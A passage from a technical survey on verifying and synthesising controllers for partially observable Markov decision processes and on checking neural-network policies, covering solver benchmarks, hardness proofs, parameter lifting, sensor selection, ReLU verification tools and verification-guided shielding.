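The two maze-alex runs have the same states and assignments and apparently differ only in the threshold. If even the best policy without the sharing rule misses the threshold, a single iteration proves that no policy exists. This probably happened in the run that took 0.6 seconds. When a policy did exist, SMPMC had to search for it, and the bound was presumably too loose to guide the search. On other models, the proof took longer. For hallway, SMPMC found a policy in seven seconds at one threshold, but no tool could prove within 30 minutes that none exists at the other.

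The threshold affects the running time of abstraction refinement too, as the maze controllers showed. On the pole-balancing problem, Češka and colleagues needed 58 seconds to sort the candidates with a threshold of 3.79 and almost half an hour with 3.73.

The rover model is probably easy because good policies are easy to find. In tests, a decision tree with a single node was enough, so the agent can prefer the same action everywhere. The obstacle models may be hard because the bound is computed for an agent that chooses separately in each state, as if it could see exactly where it is, and such an agent can easily avoid obstacles. The bound would then stay above the threshold until Z3 has fixed nearly every parameter, and the conflicts would be large. SMPMC needed only 25 iterations to prove that no policy with one memory state is good enough for Obstacles-8-3, but with two memory states neither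 it nor the other methods tested reached an answer.

### Where other tools win

On the rocks-12 model, which has 6,553 states and about 10¹⁰⁷⁶ assignments, PAYNT's abstraction refinement found a policy in 1.3 seconds, while SMPMC ran out of time. With so many assignments, the agent must be able to tell many states apart, so few states have to share an action. The best policy without this sharing requirement may therefore already satisfy it, or nearly so. In that case PAYNT can stop almost at once, whereas SMPMC uses only the policy's value and still has to search.

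As with Rocks-6-4, an extra constraint made rocks-12 easier, and SMPMC could solve it once the policy had to be a small tree. It ruled out trees with one and three nodes in under 10 seconds each and found a five-node tree in 58 seconds.

PAYNT also won on the drone models, where it found policies in between 0.6 and 13 seconds and SMPMC found none. More memory is another weakness of SMPMC, as 4x3-95 shows:

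| Memory states | Assignments | SMPMC, policy exists | PAYNT, policy exists | SMPMC, none exists | PAYNT, none exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 1.7 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 2.1 · 10⁹ | 11 s | 0.4 s | 16 s | 0.7 s |
| 3 | 3.2 · 10¹⁴ | 238 s | 1.7 s | 709 s | 19 s |
| 4 | 7.4 · 10¹⁹ | over 30 min | 149 s | over 30 min | 623 s |

PAYNT's times also grow quickly, but they start growing later. The model has only 70 states with four memory states, so each call to the model checker involves very little work, and the problem is hard because of the number of calls.

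PAYNT does not always handle memory better than SMPMC. On maze-alex, SMPMC found policies with one, two and three memory states, while PAYNT's refinement found no policy within the time limit, even with one memory state.

The single formula was clearly the fastest method once, when proving that no policy with two memory states is good enough for nrp-8, a model with 230 states. It took 108 seconds, while SMPMC took 406 seconds and 365,661 iterations, and none of PAYNT's methods finished. On a model this small, the arithmetic that usually slows the formula down takes little time, and each of SMPMC's conflicts evidently excluded little of the search space.

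### How the cost grows with the size of the tree

Each test added to a decision tree multiplies the number of possible trees. Suppose each test compares one of two coordinates with one of six thresholds, and each leaf selects one of four actions. Adding a test then introduces 12 possible comparisons and another leaf with four possible actions, so there are 48 times as many possible trees, before counting the different shapes.

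The time needed to prove that no tree exists can grow almost as steeply. For Catch-5, it rose more than twentyfold between five and seven nodes, and no proof was completed for nine. For one drone model in a single environment, SMPMC took 0.8 seconds for one node, 14 for three and 419 for five, and reached no answer for seven.

Running time does not always grow this fast. On a small obstacle model with three memory states, SMPMC ruled out all eight tree sizes, taking only 116 seconds to rule out 15 nodes. Finding a tree can also be quicker than ruling out the size below it. For the refuelling model refuel-06, SMPMC took 80 seconds to prove that nine nodes are not enough and then 39 seconds to find a tree with 11.

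Heck and colleagues treated each tree size as a separate problem, so a tree that SMPMC found for one size did not help with the next. According to *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, dtPAYNT reuses a good smaller tree by first searching among larger trees that keep its upper levels and vary only below them. This makes it more likely to find a good large tree early, which lets it discard more of the remaining trees.

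### Why some instances stay hard

All four classes are NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can solve every instance in polynomial time. Vlassis and colleagues trace the result for memoryless policies in POMDPs to papers from 1987 and 1994. Češka and colleagues proved in 2019 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a set of Markov chains contains one that meets the requirement, even if the requirement is only to reach the goal with certainty. Andriushchenko and colleagues extend the hardness result to coloured MDPs.

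The proof for POMDPs turns a SAT formula into a planning problem. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) gives a version in which each move has only one possible outcome. For the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)", the agent goes through the clauses in order and answers "true" or "false" for each variable. It sees the current variable but not which clause it is in.

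1. If the answer makes the current alternative true, the agent moves on to the next clause.
2. If not, it moves to the next alternative in the same clause.
3. If no alternative is left, it has failed. If it gets through the last clause, it reaches the goal.

A policy without memory must give the same answer every time it observes x, so it amounts to an assignment of truth values. It reaches the goal exactly when this assignment satisfies the formula. An efficient method for finding such policies would therefore solve SAT efficiently.

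The construction also shows a limit of the bound that SMPMC and PAYNT use. Without the sharing rule, the agent could say that x is true in the first clause and false in the second, and so get through every clause. The bound is therefore 1 even if the formula has no solution. It falls to 0 only when the choices made so far have falsified a whole clause, and an ordinary SAT solver detects that just as early. On such a model, the model checker gives Z3 no useful extra information. A planning problem built from the pigeonhole formulas should therefore force SMPMC to learn exponentially many clauses.

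Finding a near-optimal policy is also hard. Every policy in this construction has a value of 0 or 1, so a method that guarantees even a tenth of the best value would still have to decide whether the formula has a solution. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves NP-hardness for policies of every fixed memory size, even when the question is only whether they can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

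Finding a small decision tree is hard for a different reason, which applies even if the agent observes the full state and there is only one environment. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* proves this with the exact-cover problem, which asks whether some subsets from a given list of three-element subsets cover each of n elements exactly once. In the corresponding MDP, each element is a state with its own correct action, and every other action leads to failure, so a good tree must tell all the states apart. Each test can check whether an element belongs to a particular subset, which separates three elements from the rest. If an exact cover exists, n/3 such tests are enough, plus two more levels to separate the three elements in each subset. If none exists, every good tree is deeper. An unrestricted policy for this MDP is trivial to find, so the difficulty comes only from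 the limit on the tree.

With a small change, the SAT construction also works for robust policies. Each clause becomes a separate environment where the agent sees only that clause's variables. Every state is now fully visible, but the agent does not know which environment it is in, so it must give a variable the same value in every environment where that variable appears. A policy works in every environment exactly when these values satisfy every clause.

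Checking a finished policy is at least easy when the list of environments is short, because a model checker can go through them all. When parameters describe the environments, the list can be exponentially long. Finding an environment in which the policy fails then requires a search through a coloured MDP, which can be as hard as finding a policy for a single environment.

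## Controllers with real-valued parameters

SMPMC and PAYNT choose each parameter from a finite list, so a controller can randomise only with probabilities an engineer has listed in advance. The best memoryless policy for the robot on grey floor drives north with probability 3/4, which may not be on the list. To find this value, a solver has to treat the probability as an unknown that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

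### Values as ratios of polynomials

Let x be the probability of driving north on grey. From the start cell, the robot moves to the north-west cell with probability 0.8x and stays put with probability 0.1. From the north-west cell, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8(1 − x) and stays put with probability 0.1 + 0.8x. In all other cases it ends up in the pit.

This model is a parametric Markov chain, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are polynomials in a finite set of real-valued parameters. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, survey the methods for analysing such chains. Fixing the parameters gives an ordinary Markov chain, as long as the probabilities leaving each state lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The values s of the start cell and c of the north-west cell satisfy

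s = 0.8x · c + 0.1s and c = 0.8(1 − x) + (0.1 + 0.8x) · c

and solving for s gives

s = 64x(1 − x) / (81 − 72x)

With x = 3/4 this is 12/27, or 4/9.

The value of a parametric Markov chain is a ratio of polynomials on any region where the same transitions stay possible, because solving the equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The ratio can be very long. For example, if a run reaches the goal only when n steps succeed, with probabilities 1 − x₁ to 1 − xₙ, the expanded product has 2ⁿ terms. But for a fixed number of parameters the computation takes polynomial time, and large models with few parameters are often manageable. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, Jansen and colleagues report a ratio with 4,640 terms that took about 90 seconds to compute.

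*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) describes two ways of giving such a problem to an SMT solver. The formula can contain the equations, with one unknown per state, or only the ratio obtained by solving them, with the parameters as unknowns. Both versions multiply unknowns, as in x · c, so the solver needs nonlinear real arithmetic, which covers comparisons between polynomials over the real numbers.

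### Ten steps on a line

*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what such a solver can prove. Five cells form a line with the goal in the middle. The agent starts in one of the other four cells, each with probability 1/4, and moves left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 1/2; otherwise the agent stays put. The agent sees only its distance from the goal, so it cannot tell the two outer cells apart, or the two cells next to the goal.

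A controller with a fixed action per observation fails when the agent starts on one side. If it goes right at the inner cells, for instance, an agent that starts on the right never reaches the goal, and the expected number of steps is infinite. The agent therefore moves right with probability r at the outer cells and q at the inner cells.

On the left side, the agent leaves the outer cell with probability r/2 in each step, which takes 2/r steps on average. It leaves the inner cell after two steps on average, and with probability 1 − q it then lands on the outer cell instead of the goal. If e₀ and e₁ are the expected numbers of steps from the outer and inner cell, then

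e₀ = 2/r + e₁ and e₁ = 2 + (1 − q) · e₀

The solution is e₀ = 2(1 + r)/(qr) and e₁ = 2(1 + r − q)/(qr). The right side gives the same expressions with 1 − q in place of q and 1 − r in place of r. The average over the four starting cells is therefore

V = 1 + (A + B)/2, where A = (2 − q)(1 + r)/(qr) and B = (1 + q)(2 − r)/((1 − q)(1 − r))

To find the minimum, note that A + B is at least 2√(AB), as for any two positive numbers. The product simplifies to

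AB = (1 + 2/(q(1 − q))) · (1 + 2/(r(1 − r)))

Since q(1 − q) and r(1 − r) are at most 1/4, each factor is at least 9. So AB is at least 81, A + B is at least 18, and V is at least 10. With q = r = 1/2, V is exactly 10. The formula "V < 10" is therefore unsatisfiable, and no memoryless controller with these two observations does better than tossing a fair coin.

An agent that sees its exact cell needs four steps on average from an outer cell and two from an inner cell, so the overall average is 3. Zvizdenco and colleagues print 4, which is the value from an outer cell alone. Memory recovers most of the difference. An agent on an outer cell can alternate between right and left until it moves, and then it knows which side it is on. An agent that starts on an inner cell can keep trying one direction and turn around if it lands on an outer cell. Four memory states are enough for this, and the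 average is 4.75 steps. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024), which introduced the example, gives about 4.74 from an approximate solver.

### From controllers to parameters and back

The same construction works for any POMDP and any fixed number of memory states. Each state of the parametric chain is a pair of a POMDP state s and a memory state m. For each observation o, the parameter x(o, m, a, m′) is the probability that the controller in memory state m picks action a and switches to m′. The chain moves from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with probability

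Σ x(o, m, a, m′) · P(s, a, s′)

where o is the observation in s and the sum runs over the actions a. States with the same observation use the same parameters. Finding a good randomised controller is then the same problem as finding good parameter values. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of memory states.

Finding a controller does not require exact reasoning about polynomials. One method starts with a guess for the parameter values, replaces the polynomials near that guess with linear functions, and solves the resulting linear program to get a better guess. A model checker tests each new guess, so a controller that passes is correct. According to Jansen and colleagues, this works for chains with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters. In one test, a satellite had to avoid collisions with probability 0.995 by switching between 36 orbits.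 On a model with up to 288,000 states, the method found a memoryless policy in about 20 seconds and a policy with memory in about five minutes. If the method finds no controller, one may still exist.

Proving this is harder for randomised controllers than for deterministic ones, as far as anyone knows.

| Controller | Complexity of deciding whether a good one exists |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, fixed number of memory states | NP-complete |
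| Randomised, fixed number of memory states | complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| Unlimited memory | undecidable |

The existential theory of the reals consists of the true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that F", where F combines polynomial comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that deciding whether such a statement is true is NP-hard but requires only polynomial memory. A method for nonlinear real arithmetic can therefore be both sound and complete. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) states that the reachability problem for parametric Markov chains can be solved in polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed.

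A question about polynomials can also be turned into a parametric Markov chain, which is why the problem is complete for this class. Jansen and colleagues use the polynomial y − 2x²y as an example. It equals

2(1 − x)xy + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − y) + y − 2

Adding 2 to the polynomial and dividing by 8 leaves four products with positive coefficients 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. A chain can pick one of four branches with these probabilities and then take one step for each factor in that branch's product. The polynomial can reach 1/2 exactly when the chain can reach its goal with probability 5/16. This chain has no loops, and *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists the loop-free case as complete too.

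Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable when memory is unlimited. It is decidable for each fixed memory size, so a solver could stop searching if it could calculate the largest size a given POMDP might need. Their result implies that no general method can calculate this limit.

### Checking a region of parameter values

Region verification checks whether every choice of parameter values within given ranges meets a requirement. The usual method is parameter lifting, which lets each state choose its own value for a shared parameter. If the transition probabilities change monotonically with each parameter, only the ends of each range matter, so the result is an ordinary MDP with finitely many actions. As with coloured MDPs, its best value bounds the values of all the chains it covers.

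In an example from Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, a run reaches the target only if three steps succeed, with probabilities p, 1 − p and q. The range of p is 0.3 to 0.6, and that of q is 0.6 to 0.7. The true maximum is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.175. Lifting allows p to be 0.6 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, which gives 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294. To prove that the probability stays below 0.2, the method has to split the range of p:

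| Range of p | Upper bound | Below 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.294 | no |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.196 | yes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.252 | no |
| 0.4 to 0.47 | 0.197 | yes |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.197 | yes |
| 0.53 to 0.6 | 0.197 | yes |

In a narrow range, the values of p used in two states can differ only slightly, so splitting can make the bound as tight as necessary. But it may never prove a threshold that equals the optimum. On the five-cell line, lifting over all values of q and r gives a lower bound of 3 steps, because each side can then use its own direction. For a square of width 0.06 around q = r = 1/2, the bound is about 9.01. The bound approaches 10 as the square shrinks, but it stays below 10 for any square with q = r = 1/2 in its interior. Splitting can therefore prove that 9 steps are impossible, whereas the exact argument rules out every threshold below 10 in a single proof.

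Splitting is also why lifting works best with few parameters. Halving the range of each parameter once produces 4 regions for two parameters and 32,768 for fifteen. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the links between states have little influence. Sending the polynomials to an SMT solver is usually impractical beyond a few parameters, but it can outperform lifting on small problems. On a version of Herman's protocol with one parameter and 33 states, lifting settled 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds but only another 2% in the rest of the hour. The SMT methods settled at least 99% in 15 seconds.

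Heck, Quatmann and colleagues reduce the number of splits by merging steps that use the same parameter. In their example, the first two steps become one step with probability p(1 − p). This expression never exceeds 0.25, so the first bound is 0.175 and no split is necessary. On one benchmark derived from a POMDP, their method solved a version with 100 parameters in two seconds. Without merging, it timed out with five parameters. The method can also handle discrete and real-valued parameters together. For a power manager with 16 yes-or-no parameters and two real-valued ones, it took 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds for checking all 65,536 discrete settings separately.

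Parameter lifting also extends to models whose policy is not yet fixed. The abstraction is then a game between the policy and an opponent that picks the parameter values. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) applies this abstraction to systems with random delays. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) instead produces a formula that gives a suitable policy for each choice of parameter values.

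### Choosing what the agent can see

An engineer can often choose a robot's sensors as well as its controller. Konsta and colleagues call this the optimal observability problem. Given an MDP, a budget B and a threshold τ, the task is to decide whether the states can share at most B observations so that the expected cost of reaching the goal is at most τ. On the five-cell line, two observations that show the distance to the goal lead to 10 steps, while two that show which side of the goal the robot is on lead to 3, with a fixed action for each observation.

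With unlimited memory, this problem is undecidable too. Konsta and colleagues prove this by turning any POMDP into an MDP for which only the original observations work. They label each action with an observation, and taking an action with the wrong label makes the expected cost infinite. States that looked different in the POMDP therefore can't share an observation. Extra starting states, one per observation, use up the budget, so states that looked alike can't be given different observations either. The problem is NP-complete for deterministic memoryless policies and complete for the existential theory of the reals for randomised memoryless policies.

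In the sensor selection version, each cell has a sensor that reveals the agent's exact position when the agent is in that cell, and the budget limits how many sensors are on. All cells without an active sensor look the same to the agent. Zvizdenco and colleagues tried every placement of two sensors on a line of seven cells where moves always succeed. The best placement puts both sensors on the same side of the goal, in the two cells nearest it, and needs about 3.2 steps on average. If the sensors are to the left of the goal, an agent that no sensor detects is usually to the right of the goal, but it could also be at the far left end of the line. It should therefore move left about four times in five and right otherwise. The worst placement, with one sensor at each end of the line, needs about 7.3 steps.

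The 2024 encoding represented the choice of observation with real variables restricted to 0 and 1. Its equations therefore multiplied three unknowns: the choice of observation, the probability of an action and the value of the next state. Zvizdenco and colleagues use yes-or-no variables instead. With y(s, o) for "state s shows observation o" and v(s) for the expected number of steps from s, the main constraint is:

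if y(s, o), then v(s) ≥ 1 + Σ x(o, a) · P(s, a, s′) · v(s′)

The sum runs over actions a and next states s′, which leaves products of only two unknowns. For deterministic policies, the choice of action is also a yes-or-no variable and moves into the "if" part, so the arithmetic becomes linear. An inequality is enough, as in the formula of Češka and colleagues. Since every step adds 1 to the total, the formula has no solution for a policy that gets stuck in a loop, and no extra constraints are needed to exclude it. Z3's built-in constraints for counting yes-or-no variables enforce the sensor budget.

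The table compares the encodings on the largest sensor selection problems that Konsta and colleagues could solve. The threshold is the best value achievable with full observability. The last column shows the largest problem that the new encoding solved.

| Problem | Policy | States | Sensors | 2024 encoding | 2026 encoding | Largest solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | randomised | 61 | 30 | 17.9 s | 0.02 s | 701 states |
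| Grid | randomised | 36 | 5 | 16.7 s | 0.18 s | 256 states |
| Line | deterministic | 193 | 96 | 20.5 s | 0.02 s | 15,001 states |
| Grid | deterministic | 225 | 14 | 20.2 s | 0.04 s | 10,000 states |
| Maze | deterministic | 121 | 72 | 20.4 s | 0.02 s | 2,621 states |

The older times come from a different computer, but hardware alone can't explain differences of a hundredfold or more. Deterministic policies gained the most, as expected from the switch to linear arithmetic. For randomised policies, solving time is still sensitive to the threshold. When Zvizdenco and colleagues allowed twice the optimal number of steps on the 36-state grid, the solver returned no answer within three minutes, even though every solution for the stricter threshold also satisfies the looser one.

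Zvizdenco and colleagues also developed a faster search for the version in which states can share observations freely. It first solves the fully observable MDP and groups the states by their sets of optimal actions. It then merges these groups until they fit the budget, trying the most promising combinations first, and uses Z3 to look for a policy for each combination. The search solved randomised problems on lines with 100,001 states, compared with 1,001 for the new encoding alone.

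The search can miss solutions because it never splits a group. In a counterexample with two observations, the best action in both s1 and s4 is a, so the search gives them the same observation. However, s1 has to share an observation with s0, where the agent needs action c, and s4 has to share one with s5, where it needs action b. Action c would lead from s4 into a trap, and b would do the same from s1. The implementation therefore falls back on the full formula when the search finds nothing.

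## Checking single decisions of a neural-network policy

In synthesis, the solver chooses the policy's parameters. Training has already fixed a neural network's parameters, which may number in the millions, so the unknown is the input. A solver can search for an input on which the network picks a bad action, or prove that none exists.

### The one-step question

The question needs a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. Does any input in the region lead to a forbidden output? Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that decides from its distance readings whether to drive forward, left or right. If there is an obstacle directly ahead, it must not drive forward, even when noise shifts the readings a little. The region contains all readings within the noise limit. If y₀, y₁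 and y₂ are the network's scores for forward, left and right, and the highest score wins, the solver looks for an input in the region with

y₀ ≥ y₁ and y₀ ≥ y₂

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the robot never drives forward in this situation. If it returns "satisfiable", it also gives readings for which the robot drives forward or for which forward ties for the highest score.

The formula contains no transition probabilities, so this check doesn't need an MDP. But it covers only one decision, and a series of acceptable decisions can still end in a collision.

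### ReLU units as choices

A ReLU network repeatedly computes weighted sums and applies max(0, z) to the results. The sums are linear equations, which a simplex procedure can handle. A unit with input z and output h adds a choice:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, and linear programming can answer the question. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these "or" constraints quickly make the search too large for an ordinary SMT solver.

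*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced a solver whose theory includes the ReLU. Its simplex procedure first solves the linear constraints as if the input and output of each unit were unrelated. If the solution violates a ReLU, the procedure corrects one of the two values and then repairs any linear constraints that this breaks. The solver splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if bounds and repairs do not resolve it. For example, a unit whose input lies between 2 and 5 must be active, so the solver does not need to split it. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), ReLUs cause most of the difficulty, but Reluplex can often disregard many of them.

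A network with one input and two units shows why splitting is sometimes necessary. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 because it equals the absolute value of x. The simplest way to bound the sum is interval arithmetic, which computes a separate range for each quantity. Both units have outputs between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that their sum is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the bound of 1. The bound is loose because the two units cannot both output 1, since h₁ = 1 requires x = 1 and h₂ = 1 requires x = −1. Bounds for coloured MDPs are loose for a similar reason.

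Reluplex would look for a violation, h₁ + h₂ > 1. A possible run goes like this:

1. The simplex procedure ignores the ReLUs and returns x = 1, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1.
2. With x = 1, h₂ should be 0. Correcting it lowers the sum to 1, which is no longer a violation, so the linear constraints need another repair.
3. No repair can succeed for good, because there is no violation to find. After some attempts, the solver splits on the sign of x.
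4. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0. A violation would need x > 1, which contradicts x ≤ 1.
5. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x. A violation would need x < −1, which contradicts x ≥ −1.

The answer is "unsatisfiable", so the sum never exceeds 1. One split was enough for both units because they depend on the same input.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, follows the same approach. Marzari and colleagues list it as sound and complete for both fully connected and convolutional networks (the usual kind for images).

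### Why the question is hard

The one-step question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Katz and colleagues. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding a counterexample can be as hard as solving a SAT formula, because a small network can encode such a formula.

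One way to do this uses an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause "x or not y or z", one unit computes

max(0, 1 − x − (1 − y) − z)

For each clause of a Boolean formula, the network computes a quantity that, when all inputs are 0 or 1, is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable x, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities 0 is a solution of the formula. The network needs only one layer of ReLU units, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify.

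As with synthesis, NP-completeness means that no method is fast on every instance unless P = NP, but tools can still solve many instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks that encode formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found solutions to all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

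### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. These networks were ten times as large as those earlier methods could analyse. Each network receives five numbers about the aircraft and computes a score for each of five turn advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

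The standard test has 186 problems: four properties checked on all 45 networks, and six more checked on one network each. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, usually needed less than three seconds, although one of the harder problems took it 12.9 seconds. It ran on a graphics processor, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

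### Bound propagation with branching

Interval arithmetic fails on the two-unit network because it forgets that both units depend on x. Bound propagation, the method behind α,β-CROWN, keeps this connection by bounding each unit with linear functions of its input. If z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the line through the two end points. In the example this gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

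The x terms cancel, so the bound is exact and no split is necessary.

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Suppose a network has the units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₃ = max(0, x − 0.5), and the question is whether h₁ − 2h₃ is at most 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. An upper bound on this expression needs a lower bound on h₃, and any line a · (x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do. But at x = 0.5 all these lines are 0 and the upper bound on h₁ is 0.75, so no choice of slope proves the claim. Splitting on the sign of x does:

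- If x ≤ 0, both units are inactive and the expression is 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x. With a = 1/2, h₃ is at least (x − 0.5)/2, so the expression is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The second unit can still be active or inactive when x ≥ 0, but the proof never has to split it.

On a real network, α,β-CROWN passes such bounds through all the layers and uses gradient ascent to find good slopes. If the result is inconclusive, it splits a unit or the input region and computes new bounds for each part. This is branch and bound, which follows the same pattern as abstraction refinement for coloured MDPs. A graphics processor can compute the bounds for many parts at once.

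NeuralSAT uses bounds within an SMT-style search. Its clause-learning procedure decides which units are active, and its theory solver uses an abstraction of the network to check whether a violation is still possible. SMPMC works the same way, but with a partial policy instead of unit activations and a model checker as the theory solver. Branch and bound does not learn clauses, but α,β-CROWN uses a related technique to derive additional inequalities from its branches.

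### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools a year later. The table shows the rankings and the number of problems solved in the main track, which had 3,373 problems in 2026.

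| Tool | Place in 2025 | Solved in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,575 | 1 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,092 | 3 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2,437 | 4 | 2,637 |

Neither ranking includes Marabou, so these results do not show how it compares with the current leaders. According to both reports, the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

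The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so its fall from second to fourth place does not mean that the tool got worse. The 2026 competition had new rivals and more problems. NeuralSAT also lost points for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and would have come third without these penalties. Vibecheck, one of the new rivals, took second place. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

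The SMT-style approach does well on small networks but falls behind on larger ones, as a selection of the 2026 results shows:

| Problem set | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Encoded SAT formulas | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 160 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet images | 200 | 177 | 136 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 63 |

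The taxiing controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Verifying it for every possible image would be difficult, and most of those images could never occur. The researchers therefore connected it to a second network that generates the images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 problems about whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear rule. The answers apply only to images that the generator can produce, which may differ from real camera images.

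### Finding all the unsafe inputs

Marzari and colleagues compared tools for verifying whether sensor noise can change the action a small control policy chooses. The policies were fully connected ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), balancing a pole (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and bringing an aircraft back into formation (Dubin's rejoin). Many tools had similar running times on one ACAS Xu property, but on the other policies, bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of problems grew. A tool's performance on ACAS Xu alone is therefore no longer a good predictor of its performance on other policies.

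A single counterexample also gives little information about how common the fault is. An engineer may want to find every input on which the policy picks an unsafe action, for example to collect more training data there. An exact method splits the input space into pieces on which the network is linear and returns the unsafe parts. Finding all the unsafe inputs is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. There can also be too many pieces to fit in the computer's memory.

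Approximate methods are much faster. The table shows each method's running time and the share of the unsafe region it found. VCAS is a collision-avoidance policy for climbing and descending.

| Policy | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 100%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | – | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | – | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
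| Dubin's rejoin | – | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP, which uses bound propagation, was about 500 times as fast as the exact method on VCAS. Every input it reported in these tests was unsafe. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe rely on random samples and had errors of up to 0.5%.

PREMAP missed about 9% of the unsafe region on VCAS and about a quarter of it on LunarLander, so an input outside the reported region may still be unsafe. This does little harm if the goal is to find where the policy needs more training, but it would be dangerous to let the policy act unsupervised wherever PREMAP reported no problem. To decide where the policy can act unsupervised, it is better to search for regions that are certainly safe and treat everything else as suspect.

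### Verification-guided shielding

Corsi and colleagues use safe regions in this way while the policy is running. They trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent must avoid obstacles as it moves through a two-dimensional world. The five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five. None of the hundreds of policies the researchers analysed was safe on every input.

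A shield can prevent such failures. This separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would break a rule. In Particle World, a shield eliminated all collisions, but runs took 31 to 40 times as long. The shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions, so most checks were unnecessary.

Verification-guided shielding skips the check where the policy is provably safe. The preparation takes place before the agent is used:

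1. ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions and tests random inputs in each. It keeps splitting a region until it finds no more unsafe inputs there or decides to treat the whole region as unsafe.
2. Marabou tries to prove that each apparently safe region really is safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World, so that the agent can quickly look up whether its current input lies in one of them.

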